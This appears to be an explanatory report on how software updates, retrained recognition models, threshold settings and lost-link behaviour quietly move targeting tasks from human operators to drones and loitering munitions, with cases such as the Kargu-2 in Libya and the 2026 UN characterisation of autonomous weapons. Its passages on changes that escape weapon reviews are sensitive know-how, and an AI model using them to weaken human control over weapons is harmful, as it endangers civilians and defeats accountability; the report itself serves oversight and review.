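# How software updates add autonomy to remotely operated weapons and vehicles, and what reviews can detect

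## Remote control and autonomy, function by function

Autonomy creep is the gradual transfer of tasks from operator to machine through small changes to a system already in service. Suppose an army buys a small drone that a soldier flies by hand from a few kilometres away, watching its camera feed and using the sticks to keep a moving truck in view. A year later, the manufacturer releases a software update that lets the soldier tap the truck on the screen and have the drone follow it without further steering. The airframe, camera and radio have not changed, and the soldier still decides which truck to follow.

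The update is a convenience if the drone only takes pictures, but it automates part of an attack if the drone carries an explosive charge. Officials approved the drone for service before it could do this. The next update might let the drone find the truck again after losing it behind trees, and a later one might mark trucks that the soldier has not noticed. Whether anyone has to examine the drone again, and after which update, depends on how the change is described, and the terms "remote-controlled" and "autonomous" are too coarse to describe it.

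The UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022) describes the Ghost, a mini helicopter then on trial in Britain, which could fly by itself and use image-analysis algorithms to identify and track targets.

### The functions of a teleoperated system

A teleoperated system is a machine that a person controls from a distance over a data link. Operating an armed one involves eight functions, and software can take over most of them separately.

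| Function | Under remote control | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising | The operator corrects for wind and drift | Sensors and motors keep the machine level |
| Navigating | The operator steers along a route | The machine follows a stored route |
| Detecting | The operator notices something on the screen | Software marks possible objects in the image |
| Tracking | The operator keeps the object in view | Software keeps the object in view as it moves |
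| Identifying | The operator judges what the object is | Software compares the object with a stored profile |
| Selecting | The operator chooses what to attack | Software chooses among the matches by programmed rules |
| Engaging | The operator orders the strike and steers it in | The machine starts and completes the strike |
| Aborting | The operator calls the strike off | The machine breaks off when a programmed condition fails |

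Even a cheap quadcopter stabilises itself, because no pilot could adjust four motors by hand quickly enough, but people still call it remote-controlled. The argument is about functions further down the table. In 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought the term *critical functions* into the UN debate to describe identifying, selecting and engaging a target. It wanted to separate automation that raises legal and ethical concerns from automation of functions such as navigation or self-diagnosis.

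*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, 2026) traces how the list of critical functions has changed. The ICRC's first version, in 2014, was "acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets". In 2015 the ICRC made tracking part of selecting. The UN wording of 2026 lists identifying, selecting and engaging, and does not mention tracking. The truck-following update therefore changes a critical function on the 2014 list but, on a narrow reading, none in the 2026 wording.

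### Why single scales miss small changes

Autonomy belongs to a machine's individual functions, so a machine can have a good deal of it in one area and none in another. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) treated autonomy as a machine's ability to do an intended task without human intervention. They found it in five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability and the monitoring of a system's own health. In 2022 the MQ-9 Reaper was the only armed drone in British service capable of autonomous flight, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, but people made the firing decisions. Switzerland argued to the UN experts in 2018 that the nature of the task matters, not autonomy as such.

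Armed forces nevertheless like to rate a whole machine on one scale. The British Ministry of Defence has a framework of five broad levels, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous". Such a scale is useful for comparing very different machines, but it shows changes within one machine poorly. If each of the eight functions is either manual or automated, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, though fewer are possible in practice because a machine that cannot detect a truck cannot track it either. With all 256, at least one of the five levels would have to cover 52 or more. A drone can therefore have several more functions automated and keep the same rating. This count also ignores differences of degree within each function. Following a truck for two seconds and following it for ten minutes both count as tracking, but they leave the operator with very different amounts of work.

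A demanding definition of autonomy has much the same effect. British doctrine of 2017 reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let the ministry state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that such a definition covers very few machines and seems to serve a political aim. The ministry softened its definition in 2022. A demanding definition is also impractical for a system that changes in small steps, because no tracking update, and probably no series of them, would ever meet it. Boulanin and Verbruggen advised diplomats to set aside "full" autonomy and examine how autonomy transforms human control.

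### In, on and out of the loop

Another common set of terms describes the operator's role. With a human *in the loop*, the machine acts only on a person's command. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Human Rights Watch, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, describes such a weapon as one that chooses targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody has to approve the action and nobody is in a position to stop it.

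These terms also need to refer to a specific function. In the updated drone, the soldier is in the loop for selecting the truck, on the loop for tracking it and out of the loop for keeping the aircraft level. Calling the whole drone "human in the loop" describes only the selection.

Moving a soldier from in the loop to on the loop can take only a small engineering change. Suppose the drone shows the soldier a proposed target and waits ten seconds. The soldier is in the loop if silence counts as refusal and on the loop if it counts as consent, and a single setting determines which. Being on the loop also requires a working data link. If jamming cuts the link, the soldier can no longer override the weapon, and a supervised weapon that keeps operating becomes unsupervised without any software update.

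### The UN characterisation of September 2026

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 4 September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a report that characterises these systems. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reproduces and analyses the characterisation. The Group's wording differs in several places from its *Rolling text* (2025), the draft the Group had provisionally agreed on nine months earlier.

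| Element | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Wording of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the parts | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | Weapons and technological components "operating together" |
| Ability | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Loss of life | Absent from the main sentence; a separate clause keeps in systems that also have non-lethal uses | The engagement happens "in a way that results in loss of life" |
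| Missing human | No intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |

The Group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the new formula in the first row means the same as the old one, but Sari is not convinced. Under the older language, a component counted only if the weapon needed it to function. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. Components that merely operate together, by contrast, may form a much looser network, in which one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere validates it and whichever weapon is nearest attacks. It may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. New software on a distant server could therefore make an unmodified drone part of an autonomous weapon system.

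Both versions depend on what a system can do, regardless of how anyone uses it. Sari argues that a literal reading may include single sensors or programs that are merely able to contribute to targeting, which might then need legal review as weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty provision on checking new weapons. Lundgren and Wood call the adopted wording far too broad because a system designed only for use against objects can still kill people, for instance when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town. Neither objection settles whether a system is "capable" of a function that its maker has installed but locked, which is the most important case for software. A drone that needs only an activation code to target automatically is arguably "capable" already.

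The last row of the table has attracted less comment. The draft tied the absence of a human to the three tasks, but the adopted phrase does not. Someone could perhaps argue, then, that a person flying the drone is "operating the system" and therefore intervening, even if software picks the target.

The characterisation is not binding law. Before the final session, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft version workable and urged states not to weaken it or reduce its scope. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the text around it lost its references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those references would have been useful for systems that keep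 developing after delivery. At the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, though it still wanted the text as a basis for negotiation. At the conference itself in November, the 128 states parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

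### What "identify, select and engage" covers

Delegations more or less agree that "engage" means applying force to a target, but they disagree on the other two verbs. Sari finds five senses of "identify" in the Group's papers. It can mean detecting that an object is present, or confirming that an object is the target the operator chose. Most often now it means matching an object against a stored target profile. Some delegations also use it for people building that profile before launch, and some for the legal judgement that the object is a military objective.

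The chair removed the verb "identify" in May 2025 because the chair considered identifying a target to be part of selecting it. Some states objected that selection and identification are separate phases of targeting, and the verb was back in December.

States also disagreed about whether to join the three functions with "and" or "and/or". The adopted text uses "and", so a system doesn't qualify if a person performs any one of the functions, even nominally. Having a soldier press "approve" on every target the machine proposes, without really looking, might be enough to exclude it. States that wanted "and/or" had this loophole in mind. Their opponents feared that looser wording would cover weapons that armed forces already use lawfully, such as homing missiles.

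The chair's draft of June 2026 tried to mark the boundary by excluding any system for which the people behind the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. An armed version of the truck-following drone would be excluded, because the soldier has picked the truck. Its status is less clear after the update that lets the drone find a lost truck again. If two similar trucks come out from behind the trees and the drone follows one, the soldier did not make that choice. Sari describes the same shift in guided missiles. A missile that locks on after launch normally attacks the target its operator has in mind, but if someone widens its settings to allow any target of a given class within a search area, it comes close to being a weapon that selects its own targets.

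Sari proposes going back to two verbs, reading "select" broadly, and asking which parts of target selection people complete before activation and which they leave to the machine. This question is more useful for a system that changes in service, because a test that requires all three functions gives the same result until the machine performs all three, whereas a record of who does what changes each time a task moves between people and the machine. Sari adds, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), that operators may later delegate tasks they now do themselves, and that rules fitted to the present division of labour will soon be outdated. The proposal depends on someone keeping the record, which the adopted characterisation does not oblige states to do.

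### The limits of autonomy creep

Autonomy creep concerns functions that were absent or inactive when a reviewer examined the weapon. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, is not a case of it, because its makers designed it from the start to find its own targets. It circles over an area, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library, and dives on the source of a signal that matches. A reviewer who examines the Harpy before purchase can see that function.

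Learning in use also differs from autonomy creep. A system that learns in use changes its own behaviour in the field, without a new version from the maker. Lundgren and Wood want to keep such learning out of the basic definition of an autonomous weapon. They argue that a machine able to rewrite its program in real time almost certainly could not pass the testing required for lawful fielding, and that including it would decide the debate in advance. The December 2025 draft dealt with it separately, asking states to ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. In autonomy creep, people write and install each change, so each has a date and a version number, and someone could in principle inspect it before it reaches the field. Some cases combine the two. If a maker collects video from drones in service, retrains the recognition software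 at the factory and sends out the result, the machine's behaviour comes from learning, but people decided to release it. This counts as creep if the new software takes over more of the operator's work.

Software updates can change a soldier's role without anyone intending the overall result, and without making the system an autonomous weapon under any definition. For example, a drone that takes over detection and tracking changes the soldier's job even if it still leaves every strike to the soldier.

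Updates can also remove autonomy. A maker may switch off automatic tracking after a run of errors, or delete a type of vehicle from the target library. One release can both add and remove autonomy, for example by automating the search for targets while returning the final order to strike to the operator. A count of automated functions would then stay the same, although the operator's job would have changed.

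## How an update adds autonomy to a system already in use

Autonomy depends mainly on software, as Boulanin and Verbruggen found in their survey of military systems, so a manufacturer can add it to a drone years after building it. The manufacturer can switch on a function that the hardware already supports, replace the model that recognises objects, or fit a module with its own computer. It can also change settings, change what the drone does when the data link fails, or install an autonomy program that first ran on another machine. Some of these six changes produce an order for new parts, but others may leave no trace outside the drone's memory.

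### Code, models and configuration data

A release is a version of a system's software installed on machines in the field. It usually combines code, one or more trained models, and configuration data. In the truck-following drone, these parts would have the following roles.

| Part | What it does in the drone | What an update involves |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Steers the drone so that the truck stays in the picture | Programmers rewrite some of the instructions |
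| Model | Distinguishes trucks from other objects, using numbers learned from example images | Engineers retrain the model and replace the file |
| Configuration data | Sets how certain a match must be, which vehicles count and how long to search for a lost truck | Someone changes a value, sometimes from a menu |

Programmers can compare two versions of code line by line. This does not work for models, because retraining changes many numbers at once and a single number has no readable meaning. Engineers instead have to run the old and new models on the same images and compare the errors. Configuration data is easy to read, but a reviewer cannot interpret a value such as "30" without knowing which code uses it.

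Civil aviation has a formal term for configuration data, "parameter data item". According to *PDI's*, a guide from the consultancy Afuzion, the aircraft software standard DO-178C defines this as data that changes how a program behaves without changing its executable code, and that developers track as a separate item. The previous version of the standard had no provisions for such data.

### Switching on a function the hardware already supports

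New code alone can add a function to a drone if its camera and processor are better than its first software needed. The drone-software company Auterion makes Skynode, a module that combines a flight controller with a mission computer. In September 2025 it launched Nemyx, a program that coordinates several drones in an attack. Auterion says any compatible drone can join the swarm after a software upgrade. Its product page, *Introducing Nemyx*, reports that more than 50,000 Skynode S modules are already in service.

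With the upgrade, the drones can carry out a strike together after a person has chosen the targets. *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* (Rozouvan) describes an exercise in which an operator marked four vehicles on a screen and the drones then engaged them independently. Auterion told Janes that in a live-fire test in Florida in January 2026, one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets. In both cases a person selected the targets, which would keep the system outside the UN characterisation. But Auterion's founder, Lorenz Meier, has also said that Nemyx identifies and prioritises threats, and prioritising comes close to selecting. The public demonstrations do not establish how much of that work the software can do without the operator.

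Auterion advertises that existing fleets need no replacements and no retraining. That is convenient for the buyer, but it also removes two occasions when an armed force would notice that a weapon had changed. The parts list stays the same, and the main sign of the change is a new version number.

A version number does not always show what a system can do. In June 2025 the US drone maker Skydio added a route-planning function called Pathfinder to the software of its X10 drone, but customers had to ask the company to enable it (Skydio, 2025). Two X10s with the same version number can therefore have different abilities, and a reviewer would need the customer's account records or the drones themselves to tell them apart.

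### Replacing the recognition model

A new recognition model usually does not change which functions are automated. The machine still detects objects by itself, but it now recognises different objects or makes different mistakes.

The US Navy's Project AMMO retrains the models that underwater drones use to find mines. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, reports a contract of up to $99.7 million with Domino Data Lab, a San Francisco company, to expand this work. Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said that if the Navy needed drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic to look for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz, it could have them ready in a week instead of a year.

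The supplier, Domino Data Lab, gives more detailed figures in *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*. It says that retraining a model now takes 6 days instead of 12 months, and installing it on the drones takes 6 days instead of 6 months. If the two steps follow one another, the Navy has gone from one new model every 18 months to one every 12 days. The supplier attributes the gain to separating software updates from hardware maintenance. This separation makes oversight harder, because a drone that receives a new model between maintenance visits may not be available for inspection, as it would be during a visit.

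This route can still leave a very good record. Domino's software lets the Navy monitor how well different models perform in the field and find their failures, which is more than a reviewer would learn from reading code. Commercial release notes can give much less detail. Skydio (2026) added new detection models for following people and vehicles to the X10 in July 2026. The release notes give a new on-screen button for dropping a payload its own heading, but cover the detection models in one line under "Additional Improvements", together with higher-resolution tracking and general tuning. That line gives no error rates.

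### Adding a computer to an older airframe

Some older drones lack the sensors or computing power for a new function, so the manufacturer sells a module that has both. AeroVironment (2025), another US drone maker, offers such a kit for its Puma reconnaissance drones, including those that customers already have. The kit has downward-facing cameras, and its computer estimates the drone's movement by comparing successive pictures of the ground with readings from motion sensors. This lets the Puma work out its position when jamming blocks satellite navigation, and it switches to this method with "zero pilot input".

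Navigation is not a critical function, so the kit would not attract attention under most definitions of an autonomous weapon, but it removes a reason for the pilot to take over or abandon a flight. Three months earlier, AeroVironment had announced a laser target designator for the Puma LE, the long-endurance version, and said such upgrades were turning the aircraft from a reconnaissance aircraft into a "precision-engagement system". The aircraft's role in an attack has thus grown through separate purchases, some adding autonomy and others adding targeting equipment.

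A module is the easiest of these changes to notice, because someone has to order, weigh and attach it, and the aircraft's maintenance record should list it. Later changes to the module's software are harder to notice. The data sheet for another of the company's products, AeroVironment's *Autonomy Retrofit Kit*, describes a module that detects and tracks people and vehicles and provides an open framework for adding new autonomous behaviours. Once the module is on the aircraft, those behaviours can be added as software, and the maintenance record will still list the same module.

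### Changing configuration data

Configuration data often determines whether a machine acts by itself or involves a person. Suppose a patrol drone looks for people in a closed area. It follows any object that scores above 90 per cent and sends the others to its operator for a decision. One night, 40 objects score above 90 per cent, 120 score between 60 and 90, and 40 score below 60. If someone had lowered the threshold to 60 per cent, without changing the code or the model, the drone would have followed 160 of these objects without asking its operator, instead of 40.

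Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, made a comparable change after a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases they sent a request to remote staff and waited for confirmation. By the evening, staff could not keep up with the requests. Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though not all of them at dark lights. The company then introduced a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

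Marking a region only requires entering data, but inside that region the cars make more of the decisions they would previously have referred to a person. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment and was now refining them "to match our current scale". It had a good reason, since cars waiting for human confirmation had helped to block the streets. The same reasoning would apply to a military unit with many drones and few operators.

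Settings can also change which objects a machine looks for. A December 2025 firmware update for DJI's Matrice 4 drones lets users define the objects that trigger an alert by typing a description, supplying a picture or drawing a box on the screen. The dealer's summary, heliguy's *DJI Enterprise drones firmware updates (December 2025)* (2025), lists this as a new feature. After the update, a police force or an army can add a class of object in the field without a new release, so the summary cannot show which objects a particular user has added.

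Default modes are a third kind of setting. Until July 2026, a setting on the Skydio X10 determined whether the drone returned automatically or notified the pilot when its battery was low. Skydio removed the setting, and the drone now returns automatically unless the pilot cancels within five seconds. The update increased the drone's autonomy for pilots who had relied on notifications, because they must now act to prevent a return. It reduced the drone's autonomy for pilots whose drones used to turn back at once, because they now have five seconds to cancel.

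### Continuing after the link is lost

Lost-link behaviour is what a remotely operated machine is programmed to do when its data link fails. Under Skydio's (2024) published procedure for the X10, the drone first tries to reconnect while a timer runs. During this time, it hovers if the pilot was flying by hand, or continues any automatic task it was carrying out. When the timer expires, it returns or keeps hovering, depending on what the operator chose before the flight.

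A link can fail for ordinary reasons. In May 2026, the US Department of the Interior's *Handheld Radio Interference* warned crews not to use radios within 12 inches of an X10 controller. The interference could disable the controller, cut off communication with the drone and start an automatic return.

Pathfinder, the optional function in the X10's June 2025 release, calculates a route from data on terrain, buildings and restricted areas. Skydio says the drone can fly through places without a signal and still reach its destination, within the limits of the timer. While the signal is lost, nobody can redirect the drone or view its camera feed. Skydio still requires the pilot to stay attentive during such flights, but this is of little use without a link. Continuing is often sensible for a police drone on its way to an emergency, because a short gap in coverage would otherwise send it home.

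In an armed drone, the same change could take away the operator's last chance to call off a strike. Losing the link ends the attack under "return", but under "continue" the attack goes ahead unless the software detects a reason to stop. The operator may have chosen a truck as the target and approved the attack, but if a child walks up to the truck after the link fails, only the drone's software can stop the strike.

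Skydio's release notes list Pathfinder first, but the detailed entry puts its ability to reach a destination without a signal last, after pilot efficiency, faster routing and safe return. An operator can also get part of this effect without a new release. The X10 continues an automatic task until the timer expires, so a longer timer allows a longer flight without a pilot.

### Why large changes can have small entries

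A change log describes changes to the software, but their size is a poor guide to their effect. A redesigned map display may take thousands of lines of new code without changing the drone's behaviour in flight. Changing a setting from "return" to "continue" may alter only one word, but the drone will then continue where it would previously have returned. The code for continuing may have been in the drone since delivery, and an earlier reviewer may have disregarded it because the setting kept it inactive.

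Thresholds and lost-link settings also determine when control passes between the machine and a person. New tracking code gives a drone an ability, but the settings determine how often the drone uses it without a person's approval. A small change to one of these settings affects every flight in which the condition it covers occurs.

This change is hard to find by testing because it affects only flights that lose their radio link. On a test flight with a good signal, a drone set to "continue" behaves exactly like one set to "return". The difference appears when the link fails, perhaps months later and under jamming. Lowering the threshold for recognising a target likewise makes no difference on a test range where every target is a clean, unobstructed truck that scores 99 per cent.

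Most changes to settings are still trivial. Skydio's July 2026 release also lets pilots choose the drone's speed on some automatic flights, and requiring a full review of every such value would overwhelm reviewers. Civil aviation checks the data before the software enters service. RTCA (2024), which publishes DO-178C, explains that developers of the more safety-critical software must cover every element of a parameter file during verification, because such files can be large and complex. It compares this to the requirement to show that tests have exercised the structure of the code. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells applicants in its guidance *AC 20-115D* to establish a process for configuration data if they have none. These checks help with files that a developer prepares and submits, but less with a value that a soldier enters from a menu the night before a mission.

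### Moving one autonomy program between platforms

The last route is to install a whole program from an outside supplier. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, and it buys their autonomy separately from the airframes. A government-owned standard separates flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, from mission autonomy, which carries out the task that a human commander sets. It also standardizes the connection between them, so one company's mission program can run on another company's aircraft.

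*CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a flight in early 2026 in which Anduril's YFQ-44A jet switched in the air from Shield AI's Hivemind program to Anduril's own Lattice. The Air Force designed these jets for autonomy, so they are not examples of autonomy creep. But Hivemind has also flown the older MQ-20 Avenger drone, several Kratos aircraft and a variant of the Lakota helicopter. A Shield AI representative told the magazine that adapting Hivemind to a new platform takes weeks.

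Shield AI (2026) says its program makes tactical decisions in real time, even when the data link is down. The first flights involved simpler tasks. The commander of the Air Force's experimental unit compared the programs to student pilots who must show that they can stay in their assigned space and avoid other aircraft.

Moving a program from one aircraft to another leaves a clear record, because the manufacturer has to integrate and test it. Test results from the first aircraft may not hold on the second if the second flies faster or has different sensors. Later updates are harder to notice. According to the magazine, suppliers can revise their mission programs without worrying about the aircraft's safety, because its flight software is already settled. This separation is good engineering, but an airworthiness inspector may have nothing new to examine after an update that changes how the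 aircraft behaves in combat.

The US Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents the arrangement as a way to avoid relying on a single vendor and to deploy the best algorithms quickly on any compliant aircraft. Defense One (2026) reports that six companies are now eligible to supply the software, and that three of them are competing to build the final program, with a decision due by summer 2027. A company that had no part in an aircraft's original design could therefore supply its mission program.

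### Who can issue an update

At least three parties may change a system in service. The original manufacturer distributes the flight software and its default settings. A software supplier may retrain a model or revise the mission program. The unit that operates the machine sets thresholds, timers and target classes. The manufacturers of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft are responsible for integrating its flight and mission software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. Cheaper systems may have no one responsible for integration once they are in the field.

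Each party keeps its own records, and a change by one can alter the effect of a setting chosen by another. Suppose a unit has found by experience that its drones work well with a threshold of 80 per cent, below which they refer an object to the operator. The supplier then retrains the model, and objects that used to score 75 now score 85. The supplier's tests show better recognition and the unit's settings file has not changed, but the drones now act alone on objects that they used to refer to the operator. Neither the supplier nor the unit has a record of that change, because it resulted from combining the new model with the old threshold.

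A civilian update changed the effect of a height limit without changing the stored number. Skydio's July 2026 software for X10 drones that operate from a docking station measures the height limits of restricted zones from the ground below the drone (Skydio, 2026). Earlier software measured them from the launch point. If a drone takes off from a hill 50 metres above a valley, a 100-metre ceiling under the old rule allowed it to fly 150 metres above the valley floor, while the same ceiling now allows 100. The change makes the limit more predictable, and Skydio announced it, but an operator who checked only the stored number would miss it.

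Poor coordination between suppliers may have contributed to two accidents with US Navy drone boats in 2025. In one, a boat stalled during a test off California and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. According to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a person with direct knowledge said the causes included human error and failed communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and the two boat makers declined to comment. The report does not show that a recent update was to blame, but it suggests that software from different companies can fail at the connections between programs, which no single company can fully examine.

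Even the manufacturer's own releases may not reach every machine at once. In September 2026, Skydio (2026) sent two bug fixes to newly built X10s and to selected customers, and warned that version numbers might differ within a fleet. An inspector who examines one drone therefore cannot assume that others in the fleet run the same software.

An update may also be impossible to reverse. DroneDJ reports that a firmware package for DJI's docking stations and drones includes protection against reinstalling older versions. Such protection can stop an attacker from restoring a version with a known security flaw. But once a unit has updated all its drones, it can no longer restore the reviewed baseline, the exact version that officials last examined, or fly it beside the new version to see what has changed.

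## Loitering munitions

A loitering munition flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. Some families have been on sale for decades, and the operator's role varies between versions. It is hard to establish what any of them can do without an operator, because manufacturers advertise freely and armed forces disclose little. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) collects much of the public evidence up to early 2023.

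### From launch to impact

Soldiers can launch the smallest loitering munitions from a tube that fits in a backpack. Heavier ones usually need a catapult, and some take off vertically like a quadcopter. A rugged laptop or tablet shows the operator the weapon's position and, on most models, its camera feed. Onboard software does most of the flying. AeroVironment's marketing chief said in 2020 that the operator only indicates what the camera should look at, and the computer flies the aircraft there.

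Loitering munitions differ in how late a person can intervene. The table compares two Israeli munitions, the Harpy and the later Harop, using descriptions that Bode and Watts drew mainly from the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), and from trade publications.

| Stage | Harpy, without a data link | Harop |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The operator sets the search area and the radar frequencies to look for | The operator sets a holding area |
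| Flight and waiting | The munition flies its route and listens for a matching radar | The munition flies itself, and the operator can redirect it |
| Choice of target | The munition picks a radar that matches | The operator picks a target in the video image |
| Final dive | The munition breaks off if the radar goes silent | The operator can call off the attack and try again |

A homing missile also steers itself towards a target, but it can search only briefly and in a small area. Operators can launch a loitering munition before anyone knows exactly what it will hit. The anti-personnel and anti-armour models that Bode and Watts examined can fly for 15 minutes to 6 hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A range of 10 kilometres puts about 314 square kilometres within reach, and a range of 50 kilometres about 7,850. An operator can confine the weapon to a much smaller holding area, but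 a road there that was empty at launch may be full of cars hours later. The last two rows of the table therefore matter most to civilians, and the two weapons also differ most in those rows.

### Harpy and Harop

IAI developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defences. It has no camera, so nobody can see the target through it before impact. Around 2000, IAI developed an add-on data link that let a person designate targets remotely. The Harpy's successor, the Harop, unveiled in 2009, also has cameras, and IAI describes it as a weapon with a human in the loop. Both the add-on and the Harop gave people a role in targeting, which the original Harpy did alone, so this family of weapons did not become steadily more autonomous.

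Bringing the operator back also widened the range of targets. A Harpy can attack only something that transmits like a radar, which rules out most vehicles and all people, whereas a Harop operator can attack anything visible on the screen. In April 2016 a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said that an Azerbaijani Harop had struck a bus and killed seven military volunteers. IAI's account of the weapon implies that the operator selected the bus. Video posted online appears to show a Harop over Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed region where the fighting took place, but it does not establish who or what selected the target.

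The Harop may also have kept the Harpy's ability to find radars by itself. During the 2020 war over the same region, Azerbaijan reportedly flew old biplanes by remote control towards Armenian air defences. When the radars began tracking the biplanes, Harops detected the signals and dived on the radars. This account, by the analyst Joël Postma, fits an automatic attack, but also one in which an operator first checked each radar on camera. Bode and Watts conclude that the Harop may be technically able to strike without human assessment, although its users currently keep a person in the loop.

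IAI announced the smaller Mini Harpy, which has both a radar seeker and cameras, in 2019. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US policy group ARI, still lists Harpy-class munitions among weapons that can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. But according to the ICRC, it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded the older Harpy in an autonomous mode, even though it is a standard example of an autonomous weapon.

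### Switchblade

In 2011 AeroVironment demonstrated the Switchblade 300, which soldiers carry in a backpack. It flies for about 15 minutes, has a range of about 10 kilometres and carries a warhead for use against people. In 2020 the company introduced the larger Switchblade 600, for use against armoured vehicles. AeroVironment says in its marketing that an operator can designate a target and the munition will track it even if it moves, and that both models require "positive target confirmation" before a strike.

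In 2020 AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, suggested that the Switchblade might come to select targets autonomously with minimal human support. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that AeroVironment said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". If so, the company could automate target selection mainly by changing software. Bode and Watts report suggestions that the war in Ukraine might provide the incentive.

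These are sales claims and forecasts, and the independent evidence does not address them. In May 2022 Ukraine's armed forces released a video of what was supposedly their first Switchblade 300 strike, but a video of an explosion cannot show how much of the targeting the operator did. A 2015 US Army award notice mentions the delivery of more than 4,000 Switchblades, which gives an idea of how many the army bought but no information about their software.

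### Capability and use: the Kargu in Libya

The Kargu, made by the Turkish company STM, is a quadcopter that weighs about 7 kilograms and carries an explosive charge. It has a range of 10 kilometres, flies for about half an hour and has been in Turkish service since 2018. In a promotional video that year, STM advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and showed the drone detecting a parked pick-up truck and striking it. In the same video, STM advertised a fire-and-forget attack in which the operator enters the target's coordinates.

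Three years later, the Kargu became famous through one paragraph in a UN report of more than 500 pages, introduced by the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The paragraph deals with attacks in March 2020 by forces of the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord on General Khalifa Haftar's retreating fighters. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down these fighters. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons had a "fire, forget and find" capability and could attack without a data connection to the operator. Newspapers reported this as the first time a drone had attacked people on its own.

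The panel had claimed less than that. It described the weapons' programming but did not state which mode they operated in during any particular strike. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

An attack without a data connection can also happen in several ways. An operator could enter coordinates for the Kargu to fly to, as the 2018 video advertised. An operator could mark a truck on the screen, and the Kargu could keep following it after losing the link. Or the Kargu could search an area and pick a target itself. In the first two cases, a person chooses the target, or at least the place. The word "find" in the panel's phrase suggests the third, but the phrase describes an ability and does not document a flight in which the Kargu used it.

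The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, made a similar distinction in *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*. If the Kargu could perform every step of an attack and tell targets apart by details such as faces, as its maker claimed, it would fall under most definitions of an autonomous weapon. If it only locked on to targets and tracked them, it would be closer to a heat-seeking missile. UNIDIR considered it impossible to say whether the attack counted as the use of an autonomous weapon.

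Turkish officials denied the story in two ways. STM's chief executive said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. He was denying that the drone had the capability, which contradicts the company's earlier advertising. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed its wording but not the technology. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear mechanism for giving the final order. He was denying autonomous use, but his statement would not cover Libyan crews if they operated the weapons.

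Evidence that a drone can attack autonomously does not show that it has done so. For STM's drone, the evidence of capability is the company's advertising from before 2021, which a technical examination could confirm or refute. Showing that the drone was used autonomously would require a flight log, a recording from the control station or a reliable witness for a particular strike. Wreckage would help only if investigators could read its memory. An April 2020 photograph shows the body of a Polish Warmate munition in Libya, and the manufacturer confirmed the identification, but outsiders do not know who operated it or how.

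The UN characterisation of September 2026 refers to what a system can do, so the Kargu might meet it even if people chose all its targets in Libya. But someone investigating who was responsible for a particular death would need to know how the weapon was working that day.

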